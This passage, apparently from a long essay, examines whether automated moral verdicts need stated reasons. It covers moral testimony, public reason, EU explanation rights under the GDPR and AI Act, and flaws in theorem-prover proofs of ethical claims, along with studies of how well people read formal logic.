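where "offer" is what the stranger pays and "cost" is the cost of undoing the damage. The number β can be read as how many times the repair cost the offer has to reach before the probability is one half, and γ as how sharply opinion changes around that point.

On 148 unusual scenarios about damaging property, jumping queues and breaking a pool rule, three versions of this approach were right 83% to 84% of the time. GPT-4 reached 84% without any readable model, so the readable part did not improve accuracy, but it barely reduced it. It also predicted how many people would approve much more closely, with an average error of about 0.1 compared with 0.29. When people rather than GPT-4 filled in the features, accuracy rose to 88%. Kwon and colleagues can therefore offer a formula that anyone can dispute, for cases described in ordinary English. However, the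 formula does not reveal errors in GPT-4's inputs, such as a wrong estimate of what it would cost to repair the neighbour's windows.

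## Whether a moral judgement needs stated reasons at all

An error in GPT-4's estimate of a repair bill does no harm if the verdict on Hank's offer is still right. Suppose, then, that someone built a program whose moral verdicts were nearly always right, and that people had good evidence of this. For the borrower's promise, it returns only "wrong". People who favour logic and people who favour learned rules both assume that the borrower would still be missing something. Several accounts of what is missing exist, and they call for different kinds of explanation.

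### Taking an oracle's word for it

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys a debate about trusting other people's moral judgements. Hardly anyone objects to asking a friend whether animals can suffer and believing the answer, but many philosophers find it odd to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt the reply. *A plea for moral deference* collects their words for it in a footnote, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons pure moral testimony, and Delphi's one-line verdicts are a machine-generated version of it.

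Hills's own account, first published in 2009, is that trusting such testimony can give a person moral knowledge but not moral understanding. To understand why the false promise is wrong, the borrower has to judge that it is wrong for a certain reason, and must also be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain this in the borrower's own words
- conclude from the reason that the promise is wrong
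- draw the matching conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason
- give the right reason on being told that the promise is wrong
- do the same for the similar case

A bare verdict gives people none of these abilities, and adding a reason gives them only some, because according to Hills, moral understanding resembles know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, and comes mostly from practice.

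Understanding is useful because it lets people judge new cases for themselves. Hills also thinks that morally worthy action depends on it. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper does the right thing and may mean well, but does not act on the reasons that make the action right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Sarah McGrath.

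A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts most of this but argues that little follows from it. Testimony may give knowledge without understanding, which makes relying on it less than ideal but not bad. People do not gain understanding by ignoring a reliable source, and a borrower who disregards the oracle may end up with neither knowledge nor understanding. Some people also plainly ought to defer. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it, and argues that he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

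Hills accepts something close to this in the survey. A virtuous person would rarely rely on pure moral testimony, but some people do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Other critics, such as Paulina Sliwa, go further. She points out that the examples that make deference look strange often involve someone who doesn't know that killing innocent people is wrong. That ignorance disturbs us, and asking for help seems a sensible remedy for it.

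The critics seem right that Hills's argument gives people a reason to want explanations, but no reason to reject a reliable verdict that comes without one. The argument also applies only when a person acts on a machine's advice. If a car brakes by itself, nobody has deferred to it, so no person's action has lost moral worth.

### Reasons owed to people under someone's power

The case for reasons is stronger when the verdict decides what happens to somebody else. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017), Binns defines one party as accountable to another for its conduct if it has to justify that conduct to the other, and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. A bank that uses a program to refuse loans would owe its applicants reasons for how it designed and runs that program.

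It is hard to decide what counts as an adequate reason. The bank might cite the past successes of its machine learning methods, the science behind its psychometric test or, in Binns's more fanciful example, divine providence. An applicant could reject any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's own standards decide which reasons are adequate, but if each applicant's standards decide, anyone can veto even an accurate and fair system.

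Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It holds that rules people impose on one another must be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people could accept, without relying on doctrines that some of them reasonably reject. David Estlund's example is that even if the Pope has direct access to God's will, that access does not make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Baum and colleagues make a related claim about programs that advise politicians and judges in a liberal democracy. They think such programs must offer more than "naked numbers and probabilities", and that someone must be able to justify the programs' outputs on request.

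Public reason is a problem for Singh's approach because Kant's Formula of Universal Law is also a doctrine that reasonable people reject. If a bank refused the loan because of an Isabelle proof that starts from the formula, a utilitarian borrower could inspect every step and still reject the first line, for much the same reason that an atheist rejects the Pope's authority. Reasonable people can also reject the premise behind Delphi's verdicts, that the majority is right about morality. A more modest reason, such as "the lender would be relying on something you know to be false", would probably pass, since Kantians, utilitarians and most religious people can all accept it. A designer can write modest reasons in logic too, as Benzmüller and Parent did with rules from data protection law. So the demand for public justification counts against building a program on one philosopher's complete theory,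 but not against using logic.

Binns does not conclude that every program has to be readable. If a bank can explain a refusal only by saying that a neural network produced it, people may decide that the bank's justification fails by default. But sometimes they care more about what a system is for. For example, whether a search engine favours popular or authentic pages may matter more than how it ranks them.

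### Finding and correcting mistakes

The third argument concerns mistakes, most of which are less obvious than Delphi's approval of genocide. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, asks how anyone would know that an algorithm had wrongly denied someone a loan. A refusal looks the same whether it is based on the applicant's debts or skin colour.

A stated reason helps someone correct a moral judgement only if it is the reason that produced the judgement. Suppose a lender's program classes an application as dishonest, and the lender tells the applicant that this is because the income on the form is too low to cover the repayments. The applicant brings payslips that prove a higher income. If the program actually reacted to the phrase "I promise", correcting the income will not change the verdict, even though the stated reason was relevant and intelligible.

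In Vienna, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her included a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

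### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such decision-making exists and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as about the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for them.

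Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) does give them that right. People are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the result. "Logic" here does not mean formal logic. The Court compared the language versions and noted that the Czech and Polish texts use words that mean "procedure" and "principles".

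Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step, which is a complete trace in the terms used earlier, meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might suffice to tell someone like CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The GDPR requires a faithful account that an ordinary person can understand, but it does not require a trace.

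The EU's AI Act adds a narrower right. Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to the Act, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 can apply where a bank employee makes the final choice. According to recital 171, which Springlex prints alongside the article, the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

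It is not entirely clear when people can first use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the Act's timetable as amended in 2026. Article 86 took effect on the general date of application, 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk were postponed to 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 86 therefore covers no systems until then. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

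Like the GDPR, Article 86 requires an account of what happened, though a rougher one. Neither law requires a moral theory, so a lender that refused everyone with high debts could comply by explaining this, whether or not the policy was morally justified. The rights also do not apply to a moral verdict on its own. Someone who asks Delphi about a promise out of curiosity has no claim under either law, but an applicant might have one if a lender used Delphi's answer to refuse a loan.

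### People who cannot say why

People who doubt that a moral judgement needs stated reasons often start with how people make such judgements. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students thought this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of birth defects, an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many students then dropped the reason but still thought the act was wrong, and some said they just knew it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt later argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to defend them.

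If so, people who demand reasons from Delphi are asking for something its crowdworkers may not have had. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note that critics similarly complain that post-hoc explanation algorithms produce after-the-fact rationalisations.

In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged the evidence. They asked people whether they believed the story, and many did not accept its claim that the siblings' act was harmless. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings will probably damage the relationship has a good reason to object, even if an interviewer refuses to count it. Once Royzman and colleagues counted such doubts as reasons, along with appeals to a norm against incest, they found very few people who were dumbfounded.

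Even if dumbfounding is common, it is evidence about how people reach verdicts and doesn't settle whether they owe others reasons for them. We wouldn't accept "I just know" from a judge who sent Julie and Mark to prison. But dumbfounding does suggest that some verdicts in a dataset like the Norm Bank may have no reasons behind them for a model to learn.

### Whether machines face a double standard

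John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify an action by citing their beliefs and aims, as in "I refused because I thought he wouldn't repay", and aren't expected to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should give the same kind of explanation and that regulators who want to see a program's inner workings may be asking for more than is useful.

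*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) makes a similar point about science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen worries that nobody can guarantee that an AI classifier used all the relevant features of its input and no others. Peters replies that nobody can guarantee this for a human scientist either, because irrelevant features can influence people without their noticing. Yet it can still be rational to trust scientists' classifications.

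Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh answer that a double standard is sometimes justified, and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. There are also everyday reasons to treat the two differently. Most people have some idea of the mistakes other people make and can ask them follow-up questions. Few would have guessed that a model which handles the bear examples well would rate genocide as acceptable if it creates jobs. A biased model can also repeat the same mistake at every bank branch that uses it, rather than only at the branch where one biased loan officer works.

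The charge that we hold machines to a double standard is more convincing against people who demand a full trace of the machine's reasoning than against people who want to know which considerations decided the case, since we expect loan officers and judges to tell us that. We also usually assume that a loan officer's stated reason had something to do with the refusal. Experiments are needed to test whether we can assume the same of a language model.

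### Accuracy instead of explanation

In a 2019 argument about medicine, Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it helps. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that has done well in careful trials deserves more trust than one with only a good explanation behind it. London thinks the same applies to diagnostic programs. If tests show that one is accurate and reliable, it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate program because people can understand it.

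Robbins describes two programs whose outputs can be used without stated reasons. One analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. The other classifies photographs of moles, and if it flags one as possibly cancerous, the patient gets a biopsy. Dermatologists often can't put into words what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* extends this approach to automated decisions generally. It argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from such systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

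This reasoning depends on a test that is independent of the program's verdict. The biopsy shows whether the mole was malignant, but no comparable test shows whether the borrower's promise was wrong. Even if the lender later loses money, people who agree about the loss can still disagree about the promise. A utilitarian might object that outcomes make acts right or wrong, so one could measure accuracy by adding up the good and the harm. But this would show only how much good an act did, and no measurement shows that doing the most good is what matters.

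Delphi's score of 92.8% measures agreement with crowdworkers, who may be wrong, so it means something different from the 93% for cardiac arrest. The score would be more meaningful with a better panel of judges, or if the test used cases where the answer is beyond serious doubt. Success on easy cases is some evidence of reliability on harder ones, but Delphi's record is a reason for caution, since its worst mistakes were in cases that people find easy.

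So London's argument carries over only to the factual parts of a moral judgement, such as how likely the borrower is to repay. Examining the reasons is one of the few ways to check the rest. It isn't a very good way, since people have produced plausible arguments for terrible conclusions, but the alternative is to compare the verdict with other verdicts. A theorem prover has no external test of its moral axioms either, and supporters of logic also need reasons that people can assess.

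### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins accepts that some decisions require reasons and argues that this leaves learned models with no role in making them. What matters is the decision, not who or what makes it. If Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she has to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts to dance, "I don't know" is a fine answer. The explanation should consist of the considerations that led to the decision, so that someone can accept, challenge or overrule it. The dilemma then runs as follows:

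1. An explanation helps someone check a decision only if that person can tell which considerations are acceptable.
2. If people can tell this, they already know which considerations should decide the case.
3. If they know this, they can write the considerations into an ordinary program.
4. So wherever explanations of a learned model would help, nobody needs the learned model.

A model might reject a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A bank employee can see from this explanation that the decision is unacceptable. But the employee also knows that debt and income are acceptable considerations, so the bank could have written a rule based on them in the first place. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, an explanation can't justify anything. Robbins's example of this is a program that paints in a modern style and gives a reason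 for each brushstroke.

The dilemma seems to require logic for moral verdicts, but its weak points are steps 2 and 3. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list the good ones in advance. Someone who sees that an applicant's height is irrelevant to a loan may still be unable to write down everything that is relevant to breaking a promise, and if Dancy is right, nobody could.

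Step 3 also leaves out how considerations combine. MedEthEx's ethicists knew which duties mattered and how four cases should be decided, but they had no rule for weighing the duties until the program found one. Finally, even with a complete rule, something has to identify the rule's terms in an ordinary description of a case, which is why Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4 to fill in the features.

Robbins replies to part of this with the example of a diagnostic model that turns out to rely on a specific eye colour. If research confirms that this colour indicates the disease, doctors can add it to an ordinary program and stop using the model. By the same reasoning, a hospital could copy MedEthEx's four clauses into a conventional program and stop using the learner. The rest of the dilemma therefore supports learning rules that people can read and approve before anyone relies on them, at least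 where such rules exist. It is less effective against a learned model that handles cases no one has managed to reduce to rules, provided that people can recognise bad reasons.

Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the system, not the person it affects. An applicant may not know whether a given ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal, just as a patient can't evaluate a brain scan. This argument is plausible for credit and medicine, though the Court of Justice gives the person affected the right to an explanation. It is less plausible when the reasons are moral, because the borrower is probably about as able as a bank employee to judge whether it matters that the lender was deceived.

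### Which explanation each argument calls for

The program that reacts only to the word "false" helps separate these arguments. Suppose its verdict on the loan comes with an excellent argument against false promises, and the argument persuades the borrower.

Hills would have little to object to, because the borrower has received a justification and has begun to understand why the promise is wrong. The reasons must be correct for this, since nobody can understand why an act is wrong from a mistaken explanation, but they need not be the ones that produced the program's judgement.

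Binns, too, asks for a justification in terms that reasonable people share. The attached argument may justify the verdict in those terms, but a bank also has to defend how its program works, and it could hardly defend a program that reacts to a single word. So public justification also requires an account that is at least partly faithful to how the program reached its verdict.

The attached argument hinders anyone who wants to correct mistakes, because it directs attention away from the word that decided the case. The argument from contestability and the right that the Court recognised in CK's case both require a faithful account. Robbins's argument also requires a justification, because someone has to learn which considerations decided the case and then judge whether they were good ones.

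On the other side, Zerilli and colleagues would settle for the kind of reasons that people give one another, and London would do without reasons where a test can replace them. None of these arguments, for or against, requires a complete trace. The borrower is not owed a record of every step, though an engineer may want one to find a bug.

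## Whether a checked proof explains a verdict to the people it affects

If people are owed reasons for a moral verdict, a proof can supply them, and some researchers think there is no better way to do so. In *Explanation by Automated Reasoning Using the Isabelle Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2021) calls reasoning a very natural way to explain something and "the most complete possible one", because it provides a mathematical proof about a formal model. Benzmüller and colleagues also expect explicit ethical theories to support "intuitive user explanations".

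Kammüller accepts that different people, such as a security analyst and an ordinary user, need different explanations of the same threat. But once a proof is shortened and reworded for the borrower, Isabelle's guarantee covers only the formal lines, and the borrower has to trust that the English matches them.

### A certificate and an understanding

In a recent case in mathematics, checking a proof and understanding it were separate steps. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*) that the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, certified the proof. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also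 gone through the proof and understood it.

The certificate gives everyone a reason to believe the theorem, including people who couldn't follow any of the proof. The experts gained something closer to what Hills calls understanding. They can presumably explain the argument in their own words and judge whether its ideas would work on a related problem.

A certificate is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but the borrower usually wants to dispute the axioms and assumptions, which the certificate does not justify.

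### One proof with steps and one without

Isabelle accepts proofs written in very different styles. The proof of Gewirth's principle that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being is at the readable end. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, worked from a summary by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld and labelled their formal lines with the numbers of its main steps:

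- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
- (2) E is good, at least in my eyes.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- (5) I therefore have a claim right to them.
- (13) Every agent therefore has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

The formal proof gets from (5) to (13) by ordinary generalisation. "I" stands for an arbitrary agent, so what the proof shows about me is true of every agent.

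Several smaller steps lead from (4) to (5), and each cites the facts it uses. I ought to have freedom and well-being, so it ought to be possible for me to have them, so nobody ought to interfere with them. The last step relies on an axiom that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is not possible. A critic might object to this axiom, because it implies that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, somebody has interfered with it. Someone reading Gewirth's prose would probably not question the word "interfere".

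The proof that joking is permissible, in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, is at the other end. After the assumptions and the conclusion, it consists of one line:

by (smt assms(1) assms(2) assms(3) case_prod_conv)

This line gives an automated solver the problem, three of the lemma's assumptions and a library fact about pairs. An equivalent explanation for the borrower would be a list of premises followed by "and a computer confirms that the verdict follows". It would accurately list the facts the solver received, but would not show how they lead to the conclusion.

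Users can't always generate the longer kind of proof automatically. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) tried "without much success" to have Sledgehammer write its proofs in Isabelle's more readable style. Two people wrote by hand the lines that make the Gewirth proof readable.

### A labelled step that the proof doesn't need

Even labelled steps can mislead. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's argument needed premises he had not stated, and one of those they added is meant to express the idea of seeking the good. Slightly simplified, it applies to every state of affairs φ and every agent a:

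if φ is possible, then O⟨φ | it is a priori that φ is good for a⟩

In English, the premise is that any possible state of affairs is obligatory in any context where it is, almost by definition, good for the agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work.

Read literally, the premise seems very strong, because it implies that every possible state of affairs is good for every agent. The formalisation uses the logic of Carmo and Jones, in which nothing is obligatory in an impossible context. So the premise can be true only if, for every possible φ, the context "it is a priori that φ is good for a" is possible too. The formalisation also makes "it is a priori that" true at every world or at none. If this context is possible, it is therefore true, so φ is good for a.

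The proof derives step (4) from the added premise and an axiom that freedom and well-being are possible. Neither this derivation nor any later line uses step (2), so the agent would have the right even without acting for any purpose. Another axiom states that it is possible to lack freedom and well-being, so nearly the same lines would also give every agent a claim right to lack them.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check consistency after each group of axioms. When they added an axiom that freedom and well-being are neither guaranteed nor impossible, Nitpick found that a model needed at least two worlds. But the problem with the added premise isn't a contradiction, because the logic allows a duty to have something to coexist with a duty to lack it. It combines duties only if someone could meet them together.

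If this reading is right, the labels summarise Gewirth's argument fairly but misdescribe the formal proof. A user could have found the difference by deleting a premise that the English explanation relies on, here that the agent acts for a purpose, and running the proof again. If Isabelle still accepts the proof without that premise, the premise isn't needed, and the explanation should not present it as the reason for the conclusion.

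### Why no joke is well-formed

Singh's proof about jokes has a different fault, which is harder to find because there are no intermediate lines to compare with the English. A reader can trace it using the definitions printed in the paper, although the program's source code could differ from them.

The proof assumes the maxim is well-formed for every person at every world. As printed, this assumption means the circumstances always hold, the goal never comes about and nobody ever performs the act, so "everyone wills the maxim" can't be true at any world.

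The proof also assumes that the maxim is a joke, which means that its goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. If "requires" is also read as an ordinary conditional, a goal requires belief when someone believes the falsehood at every world where the goal comes about. A joke's goal must therefore come about at some world where nobody believes the falsehood. But well-formedness has already ruled out every world where the goal comes about, so on this reading no maxim can be both well-formed and a joke.

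The lemma's assumptions then contradict each other, so anything follows from them. Isabelle would equally accept a proof that joking is forbidden or that it is compulsory.

The facts given to the solver support this diagnosis, whatever the exact definition of a joke. They concern circumstances, acts, goals and beliefs, not obligations. An act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it, and facts that don't concern obligations can't rule one out unless they contradict each other.

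Kant's test could not have filled the gap. As printed, the Formula of Universal Law is a one-way conditional under which a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable. Nothing follows about a maxim that passes, so the axiom alone cannot show that an act is permissible. To reach Korsgaard's conclusion about jokes for a reason like hers, Singh would need another axiom stating that a maxim that passes the test is not prohibited. The proof that one may lie to the murderer at the door probably needs this axiom too, since that proof cites only that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door.

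Singh checked only the axioms for consistency. Nitpick found a model of them, but that model could contain no well-formed jokes. Checking a lemma's own assumptions is a separate step, in which the user replaces the conclusion with "False" and asks Isabelle to prove it. If Isabelle succeeds, the assumptions can't all be true, and the original proof doesn't support the verdict. Anyone with the source code could do this in a few minutes.

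So a patient reader with the definitions can find a fault like this by hand, which nobody could do with Delphi's parameters. But to look for it, the reader would have to distrust a proof that Isabelle had accepted and whose conclusion almost everyone already believes.

### Extracting the reasons that matter

In any case, the borrower needs something shorter than a proof. HERA, a library of programs for ethical reasoning, can produce short explanations from the same formula that gave the verdict. Lindner and Möllney explain the method with a small trolley problem in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. A runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it, but it will then kill person 2.

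One of several principles HERA can apply to this case, do-no-harm, permits an action if and only if it causes no bad consequence. An action causes a consequence if the consequence would not have occurred without it. HERA's models also treat refraining as never causing anything. The principle therefore forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining.

The full condition for refraining to be permissible covers both deaths and both survivals, and requires that none of the four be both bad and caused by refraining. Nobody would want to hear all of that, so HERA looks for three kinds of reason in it:

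- A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. One example is that refraining does not cause the death of person 1 and does not cause the survival of person 2.
- A *necessary reason* is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different. One is that refraining does not cause the death of person 1. Another is that the survival of person 2 is not both bad and caused by refraining.
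- A *necessary part of a sufficient reason* belongs to both. Here there is only one, and HERA can turn it into a sentence: refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1.

That sentence is short, and it is faithful because HERA derived it from the formula it used to decide the case. It also makes the principle easy to dispute, since many people would reply that the bystander could have saved person 1 and chose not to.

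A misprint in the paper shows why extracted reasons are useful. The paper defines "bad" as a value above zero, which is also its definition of "good". A program that followed this definition would still forbid pulling the lever, but its reason would be that pulling the lever saves person 1. The verdict alone would not reveal the mistake, but a reader would easily notice it in the explanation "pulling is impermissible because person 1 survives".

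The method has trouble when a verdict has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the borrower's false promise will cost the lender money and also ruin the lender's business partner. Either consequence is enough for do-no-harm to forbid the promise, so each is a sufficient reason but neither is necessary, and HERA can find no necessary part of a sufficient reason. A borrower who is told only about the lender's loss might arrange to cover it and be surprised to get the same verdict. To contest the verdict, the borrower needs to know the necessary reason, which is that the promise harms the lender *or* the partner.

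Lindner and Möllney mention other limits. HERA doesn't take into account what the listener already knows, so someone who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may not see why causing a death counts against an action. Some of its reasons are also the wrong kind. For example, explaining a visit to a friend in hospital by saying that "visiting does not cause harm" is true but rather hurtful. Finding the reasons can also be slow. For the principle of double effect, it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

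HERA's explanations also depend on choices that they don't mention. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Bentzen and Lindner (2018) use HERA to formalize Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. They offer two readings of "treated as a means". Under the first, an action treats people as means only if they are affected by something that helps bring about the agent's goal. Under the second, it treats everyone it directly affects as a means. In the usual trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, the first reading permits pulling the lever and the second forbids it. Both readings forbid the false promise, because the borrower's goal of keeping the money harms the lender. "You treated someone merely as a means" therefore fully explains a verdict only to a person who knows which reading the program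 used.

### Finding the assumption behind a paradox

Theorem provers can also explain an argument by showing which assumptions it doesn't need. Parent and Benzmüller did this for Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

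They worked with a smaller version, the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ contains the same people as A plus others whose lives are less good but worth living. B is as large as A+, but everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ and below the level in A. Three judgements about them seem plausible:

1. A is better than B.
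2. A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
3. B is better than A+, since it has a higher average and no inequality.

If "better than" is transitive, the second and third judgements imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have proposed giving up transitivity, but many find this too drastic.

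Parent and Benzmüller wrote the judgements in system E, which ranks possible worlds. They defined "A is at least as good as B" as "given a choice between A and B, A is permitted". For "A is better than B", they added that B is forbidden. They then changed the conditions on the ranking, using Sledgehammer to look for contradictions and Nitpick to look for models. They also tried two definitions of the best worlds. An *optimal* world is at least as good as every alternative, while a *maximal* world merely has no better alternative.

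| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best means optimal | Best means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| No cycles of "better than" | Consistent | Consistent |
| "Better than" is transitive, "equally good" need not be | Consistent | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| "At least as good as" is transitive | Contradiction | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds |
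| The same, and any two worlds are comparable | Contradiction | Contradiction |

An interval order allows for differences too small to notice, so x can be as good as y, and y as good as z, while x is better than z.

Unlike the informal argument, the table shows that the contradiction doesn't require full transitivity, and that someone who wants to keep all three judgements can keep part of transitivity, for example by ruling out only cycles. The right-hand column also reveals an assumption few people would think to question, that the number of possible worlds is finite. For that column, Sledgehammer handled only models with up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They don't recommend allowing infinitely many worlds to escape the paradox, because the logic then has other problems.

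This is a good explanation of why the judgements conflict, and a similar one could help the borrower. A program could report that the verdict on the promise still follows without the assumption that the lender will lose money, but not without the assumption that lenders would stop believing such promises. The program would not settle which assumption to give up, a question Parent and Benzmüller leave to philosophers.

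### What readers make of formal rules

A checked proof helps only people who can follow it, and until recently hardly anyone had tested whether people can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. None included a test of the claim on anyone other than its authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of logical rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some plan that obeyed them could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They received money for each correct answer.

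On average they got 45% right. With three options, guessing at random would give 33%. But in half of the scenarios every permitted plan won, so a person who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to answer that the rules guaranteed a win. They were usually right when the rules did guarantee one and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

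Rewriting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English. This result is evidence against the idea that a formal explanation only needs translating.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's accuracy by having them draw routes before answering. They gave 55 participants ten similar problems, each with only two possible answers. One group had to draw three winning routes before answering that the rules guaranteed a win, or one losing route before answering that they did not. A second group did the same and was also told whether its routes obeyed the rules, while a control group simply answered. Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and the groups did not differ significantly.

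People do better on narrower tasks. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and were right more often than Siu's participants. They made many mistakes when translating English into logic but tended to do well when translating logic into English. In an earlier study, summarised by Siu and colleagues, students learning the specification language Z answered 89% of questions correctly on recognising symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

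These results concern robots and software, and no participant had to follow a moral proof. The borrower who reads a five-line derivation has an easier task than Siu's participants, because the derivation covers one case and already lays out the steps. But a person who wants to know whether a moral theory is safe to build into a machine must find out whether its rules ever allow something terrible, and Siu's participants did worst at much the same task.

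Familiar words may make a proof harder to understand. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about a specification as if it were ordinary language, especially when it referred to real things. Names such as "joke", "well-formed" and "good" encourage this. A reader who sees "well-formed" is likely to think of the English explanation beside it instead of working out when a negated conditional is true.

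Research on ontologies, which are collections of logical definitions that computers use to classify things, has a similar example. To explain a conclusion, an ontology tool can list the smallest set of statements that implies it, known as a justification. In 2011 Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied how hard these are to understand, and one of their examples runs roughly as follows:

- No person is a movie.
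- Everything R-rated is a movie.
- A thing is R-rated if it has a thriller script or if all its violence levels are high.
- Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

These statements imply that there are no people. A person can't have a violence level, because anything with a violence level is a movie and no person is a movie. But if a person has no violence levels, it is trivially true that all the person's violence levels are high, so the person is R-rated and therefore a movie, which is a contradiction. The justification is complete in only four lines, but most readers will need the intermediate steps spelled out. It is hard to follow because it relies on the same kind of empty truth that made Singh's maxims prohibited.

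The way a logical specification is presented can affect how well people understand it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with a background in science or engineering, who read instructions for a block-sorting robot. They understood the instructions faster and more accurately when the task was broken into levels than when it was written as a single flat formula. The analysis excluded people who did badly on the objective questions, so it may be weak evidence about readers who find logic difficult.

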